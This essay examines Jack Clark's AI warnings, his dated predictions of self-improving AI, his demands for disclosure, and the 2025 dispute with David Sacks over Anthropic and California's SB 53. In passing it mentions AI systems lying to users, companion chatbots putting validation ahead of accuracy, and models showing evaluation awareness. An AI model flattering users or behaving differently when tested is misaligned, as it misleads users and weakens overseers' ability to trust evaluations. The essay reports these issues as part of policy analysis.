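Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have been badly misled. He compared estimates of the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap is expected, because METR's human testers are new to each task, while a lab's own staff know the project and work faster. But a gap that large is a good reason not to read 27 hours as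 three days of an employee's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six models, including the two in the title, attempted real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

A year after Clark's talk, his third stage describes Anthropic, at least, much better than it did then. AI does a larger share of the work there than most people outside his audience would have expected. But no published evidence shows a lab where AI designs the next model without people.

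### What Clark predicts now

Clark himself has become more specific. On 20 May 2026 he gave a lecture at Oxford, which he published in his newsletter. There, Clark (2026), in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, said that an AI system able to develop its own successor could arrive "within the next two years, and possibly sooner". He compared it to a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head. Later in the same lecture he gave a list of dated predictions:

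- By April 2027, a team of humans and an AI system makes a discovery that will later win a Nobel Prize.
- By November 2027, companies that run themselves earn tens of millions of dollars.
- By December 2028, AI systems can design their own successors autonomously.

The last date is seven months past the two years he had just mentioned. He most likely thinks it could happen by May 2028 and expects it by the end of that year.

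Some of his confidence came from what he saw at work. He went on paternity leave in November 2025 and returned in late February, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Some colleagues had stopped writing code and were managing AI systems that wrote it for them. Claude wrote most of the company's code, and much of the human effort was moving to checking it. In one experiment, a single researcher ran a team of nine AI research agents. This is a founder's account of his own company, but it fits METR's later finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It also suggests that the need for human checking could slow the process. Clark says people often hold the systems back, and that one of the company's largest tasks is working out how to get out of the systems' way. He doesn't say how the company would then catch a mistake like the one in the boat race.

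Clark never suggested slowing down in Berkeley, but at Oxford he said that if it were possible to slow AI development "elegantly", to give people more time, that would likely be a good thing. He thinks commercial and geopolitical rivalry stands in the way. The slowdown he has in mind is coordinated and global, so it doesn't require any single company, including his own, to go first.

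## What did Clark ask for, and how did people respond?

Clark's requests are mild compared with the alarm that precedes them. He wants people who work in AI to say how they feel about it and then to listen to everyone else. He thought they had barely talked about their feelings all weekend.

He explains this with a nightmare that a schoolteacher in his wife's family described to him at Thanksgiving. In the dream, the teacher was stuck in traffic behind a car that wouldn't move, and honked and screamed at it while knowing that it was a robot car and that nothing would help. Clark bets that many people now have similar dreams about AI companions, AI systems that lie to them or losing their work to AI. He says people in the field should spend less time arguing for their own accounts of how AI could go wrong, such as self-improving AI or bioweapons, and more time listening to labour groups, social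 groups and religious leaders. He also says the rest of the world deserves a vote.

Clark spent most of his talk describing how AI could go wrong, and he wants insiders to keep warning people. He plans to tell far more people what worries people at the labs, ask how they feel, and build a policy from their answers. But people who have just heard AI described as a creature in the dark may well report different fears from people who haven't, so the plan involves persuading people as well as listening to them.

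Clark also doesn't say what should happen if the public wants something the companies would hate. In the round-up where he praised the essay, Mowshowitz discusses polling in which Americans across party, income and education wanted AI companies to be liable for a wide range of harms, including harm from a chatbot's advice. Mowshowitz thinks chatbots probably could not survive so strict a standard. In Berkeley, Clark had suggested a liability shield for companies that report their own failings, so a policy based on listening to the public might be quite different from his.

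### Three demands for data

Clark tells the public to "force us" to share three kinds of information, each matched to a fear. By December 2026 the three demands had fared very differently:

- People anxious about employment should demand economic data. Disclosure here still seems to be voluntary. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index, which *Anthropic Futures Forum DC*, an account of a company event, describes as tracking the adoption of AI and its economic impact.
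- People anxious about mental health and child safety should make companies monitor for harm on their platforms and share the results. In the week the essay appeared, Newsom signed SB 243, a California law under which chatbot operators must have procedures to prevent suicide and self-harm content and must refer users to crisis lines. According to Hard Fork's *California Regulates A.I. Companions + OpenAI Investigates Its Critics* (2025), operators must also report data to the state's public health department.
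- People anxious about misaligned AI should make companies publish details about it. This demand has got furthest. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) notes, and Anthropic and OpenAI soon issued the frameworks it requires.

At about the same time, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter child-safety bill. It would have barred companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of putting validation ahead of accuracy, the fault Clark illustrated with his friend's manic episodes. Mowshowitz doubted that any developer could meet that standard.

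Some critics of SB 53 say it lets companies evaluate themselves. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, answered in Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026) that the public and outside experts do the evaluating, because they can read what the companies publish. His answer is fair but incomplete, because outsiders can evaluate only what the companies let them see, and Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence out of public view.

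Another weakness of Clark's design is that it relies on people to ask about what they fear. Many people worry about their jobs, but hardly anyone outside the field would have known to ask about evaluation awareness.

Clark is sure that some crisis will come, and he wants a transparency regime in place before it does. This means rules or settled practices that make AI companies publish data about their models and the models' effects. He sees AI policy moving from a conversation among elites to a public one, and he says a public crisis makes it politically easier for politicians to take more ambitious measures. The published data would give them evidence to base those measures on. The regime has to exist before the crisis because it is hard to reconstruct how chatbots affected their users before anyone was collecting data.

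Clark names no bill, not even SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. He proposes no limit on development and no pause.

### Sacks's charge

On 14 October, the day after publication, David Sacks shared Clark's post about the essay on X and wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company or industry bends regulation to serve its own interests, often against smaller rivals. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

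The case that Anthropic benefits from regulatory capture is stronger than Sacks made it in his post. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, while OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could live with it. Anthropic also opposed the measure that would have suspended state AI laws for ten years. States therefore remained free to pass their own, and Sacks counted more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and 118 laws already passed. Each state can set its own deadlines and decide what companies must report and to whom. A company with billions in revenue can hire people to comply with fifty sets of rules, which a startup can't do. Anthropic could therefore gain from these bills without having written any of them, and an alarming essay by one of its founders might well increase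 the demand for more.

SB 53 is weak evidence for this argument. It exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, while Anthropic's revenue was running at about $7 billion a year, so the law burdens Anthropic and its largest rivals. The claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the wider wave of state bills has even less support. Mowshowitz could not remember the company endorsing any other state bill outright. It had pushed to weaken SB 1047, the tougher California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and even then did not endorse it. One company's lobbying also cannot explain the Senate's near-unanimous vote against suspending state laws.

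Part of the charge is still valid, because by opposing the suspension Anthropic helped keep startups exposed to any laws other states might pass, which might not include an exemption like California's.

Mowshowitz also wrote that Sacks had praised SB 53 only a week earlier as a good candidate for a national framework, which overstates what Sacks is known to have said. On the All-In podcast of 3 October, transcribed in Speak AI's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, Sacks said that if the law were only about safety reporting, it would be red tape but "wouldn't be so bad". He objected to multiplying it across fifty states, which he called a trap for startups, and he expected many more bills from California. MeriTalk reported his remarks similarly.

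A draft executive order from the Trump administration later called SB 53 burdensome. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* names Sacks as the order's likely author, but that is a guess. Sacks tolerated the law only grudgingly. Even so, his tolerance is hard to reconcile with the accusation, because SB 53 was the one state bill Anthropic had clearly endorsed, and he didn't much mind it on its own.

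### The replies

Clark was conciliatory, telling Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing and that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. On X he offered to work with Sacks, said that a federal standard would be best, and argued that simple rules would help the whole industry if they included a threshold to protect startups. He compared disclosure to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft. But governments also approve medicines and aircraft before anyone can sell them, so the comparison supports more regulation than Clark was asking for.

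He also warned Sacks that without sensible rules, AI could end up with the kind of "reactive, restrictive" regulation that he thinks befell the nuclear industry. In his Berkeley talk, Clark had presented a crisis as a chance for more ambitious policy, whereas to Sacks he presented disclosure as a way to keep the reaction to a crisis under control. Each audience heard the argument it was more likely to welcome, but the two are compatible, since better evidence could support strong rules where they are needed and prevent foolish ones.

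Others defended Clark's sincerity. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes on AI policy, asked Sacks whether he had considered that Clark simply meant it. An employee of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, who posts as Roon, thought Anthropic was obviously sincere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argued that nobody would publish something that sounds so mad to ordinary people without believing it. Mowshowitz pointed out that the essay asked for things like having conversations and listening to people's concerns, which would be odd to call a scheme. He had criticized Anthropic before the row, complaining in *Bending the Curve*, his account of the conference, that the company sometimes provoked the White House for little gain and at other times held back for little gain.

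On 20 October Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, notes that Hoffman is a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock and disclosed that it had invested in Anthropic. His praise is weak evidence because he has a stake in the company through Greylock. Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman's political donations, then said the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to bring in "woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states.

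Dario Amodei replied the next day with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He listed Anthropic's work for the government, including a Department of War agreement worth up to $200 million, and praised remarks by Vice President JD Vance. Like Clark, he preferred a national standard, but he said AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He added that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the startup exemption in SB 53, and he argued that damaging startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers.

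The exemption is the best point in the statement, and the one about customers is less convincing. Anthropic benefits from startups that build products on Claude but not from those that train rival models, so it could profit from rules that helped the first group and hurt the second. The goodwill Amodei was seeking didn't last. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on its use in war.

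By then both sides said they wanted a single national standard. Their practical dispute had always been about what states should do until Congress passed one. In Bloomberg's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026), Sacks said in March that Congress could do so within months, but it had not by early December.

### Sincere people can still profit

Much of the argument that October was about whether Clark meant what he wrote. Albergotti (2025), Semafor's technology editor, concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That is probably right, since Clark had been making similar arguments for years and the essay gave the company's opponents an easy target.

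But Anthropic can benefit from a fear that its founders really feel. Albergotti quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that the staff's concern is sincere but still calls the company's mission hypocritical. Shapira thinks Anthropic benefits from presenting safety as a problem, and that its decision to build AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to do so. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* adds that frightening talk can make an AI company seem more powerful and more valuable. The outlet thought this point would be more persuasive if it didn't come from Sacks and Elon Musk, who had found a more direct way to shape regulation by working for the president. That's a good reason to distrust them, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about Anthropic.

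Sacks wrote of a strategy, which implies intent, so Clark's friends naturally answered him on intent. But a rule can protect large companies whatever its supporters intend, and a cynical company can support a good rule. To find out whether Anthropic was capturing regulation, one would have to look at whom each rule covers, what compliance costs, and whether the company also supports rules that hurt it. SB 53 does fairly well on whom it covers, but it provides less evidence about whether Anthropic supports rules that hurt it, because the company already published much of what the law requires.

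### Krishnan's criticism

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, joined in the same week. Some of what he wrote was as hostile as Sacks's post, including a claim that an "AI safety industrial complex" was trying to sneak in national laws through California. The hope that California's law would shape national policy was public. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, presented SB 53 as a possible blueprint for a national framework, and Wiener has said it would make a good one.

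Krishnan's more interesting argument was that AI safety organisations do good technical work but employ too few people who disagree with them. He asked how many of their staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10%, and why so much forecasting of AI progress depended on funders such as Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long paid for work on AI risk. He also asked how often these groups talked to people who use and sell AI, or to sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor.

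Mowshowitz thought this was a fair challenge to forecasting and advocacy, but less so to technical research. He answered the point about funding by saying that almost nobody else would pay for the forecasts, and noted that Open Philanthropy had given Narayanan $863,143 to develop a test of how well AI does AI research. Ó hÉigeartaigh was irritated by Sacks but conceded more. He agreed that parts of the field had become too fixed on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom, that forecasters had sometimes drawn on too narrow a range of experts, and that safety groups' lobbying had real influence, especially on the Biden administration. The point about timelines looks weaker now, after a year of such rapid progress, but the others don't depend on how fast AI improves.

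Krishnan and Clark agreed here more than either seems to have noticed, since both thought that people who worry about AI talk too much to each other. Clark wanted them to talk to unions and religious leaders, and Krishnan wanted them to talk to businesses and households that use the technology. A year later, Krishnan was listed as a speaker for the next edition of The Curve, according to Golden Gate Institute's *The Curve*.

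### Was it too little?

Clark's request may be far too small if he is right about the danger. Shakeel Hashim, who had moderated Clark's session, made this objection against Amodei in a January 2026 Transformer article, *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. Amodei had written a long essay warning of civilisational catastrophe, but he proposed to start with transparency laws, which would supply the evidence for binding rules later. He feared that overly prescriptive laws passed too early would become safety theatre. Hashim answered that Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years, whereas California had taken almost three years after the release of ChatGPT to pass a light transparency law. He saw no reason to think that politicians would pass binding rules, the harder step, in less than a year.

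The objection also applies to Clark, though with less force. His 2025 essay gives no date for the worst dangers, and he expects a crisis to make politicians move faster than they normally would. This is a gamble, because the crisis has to be bad enough to frighten Congress and mild enough to leave time for new rules. Disclosure may also be of little use during the crisis itself. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticizes the California law for having no emergency response. ARI also warns that Congress updates its laws so slowly that a federal copy would need an agency with power to change which models and incidents the law covers.

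Some of the people who wrote the transparency laws have since asked for more than transparency. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, Wiener and legislators from other states called on frontier labs to immediately negotiate an agreement on the pace of development that third parties would verify.

Hashim also thought timid proposals make it easy to dismiss the warnings as hype from a company that wants to shape regulation in its favour. Bolder proposals may not do much to prevent that. After reports in 2026 that Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development, one expert dismissed the call as a marketing trick, according to the Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*. She said the company either lacked evidence for its claims or wasn't sharing it.
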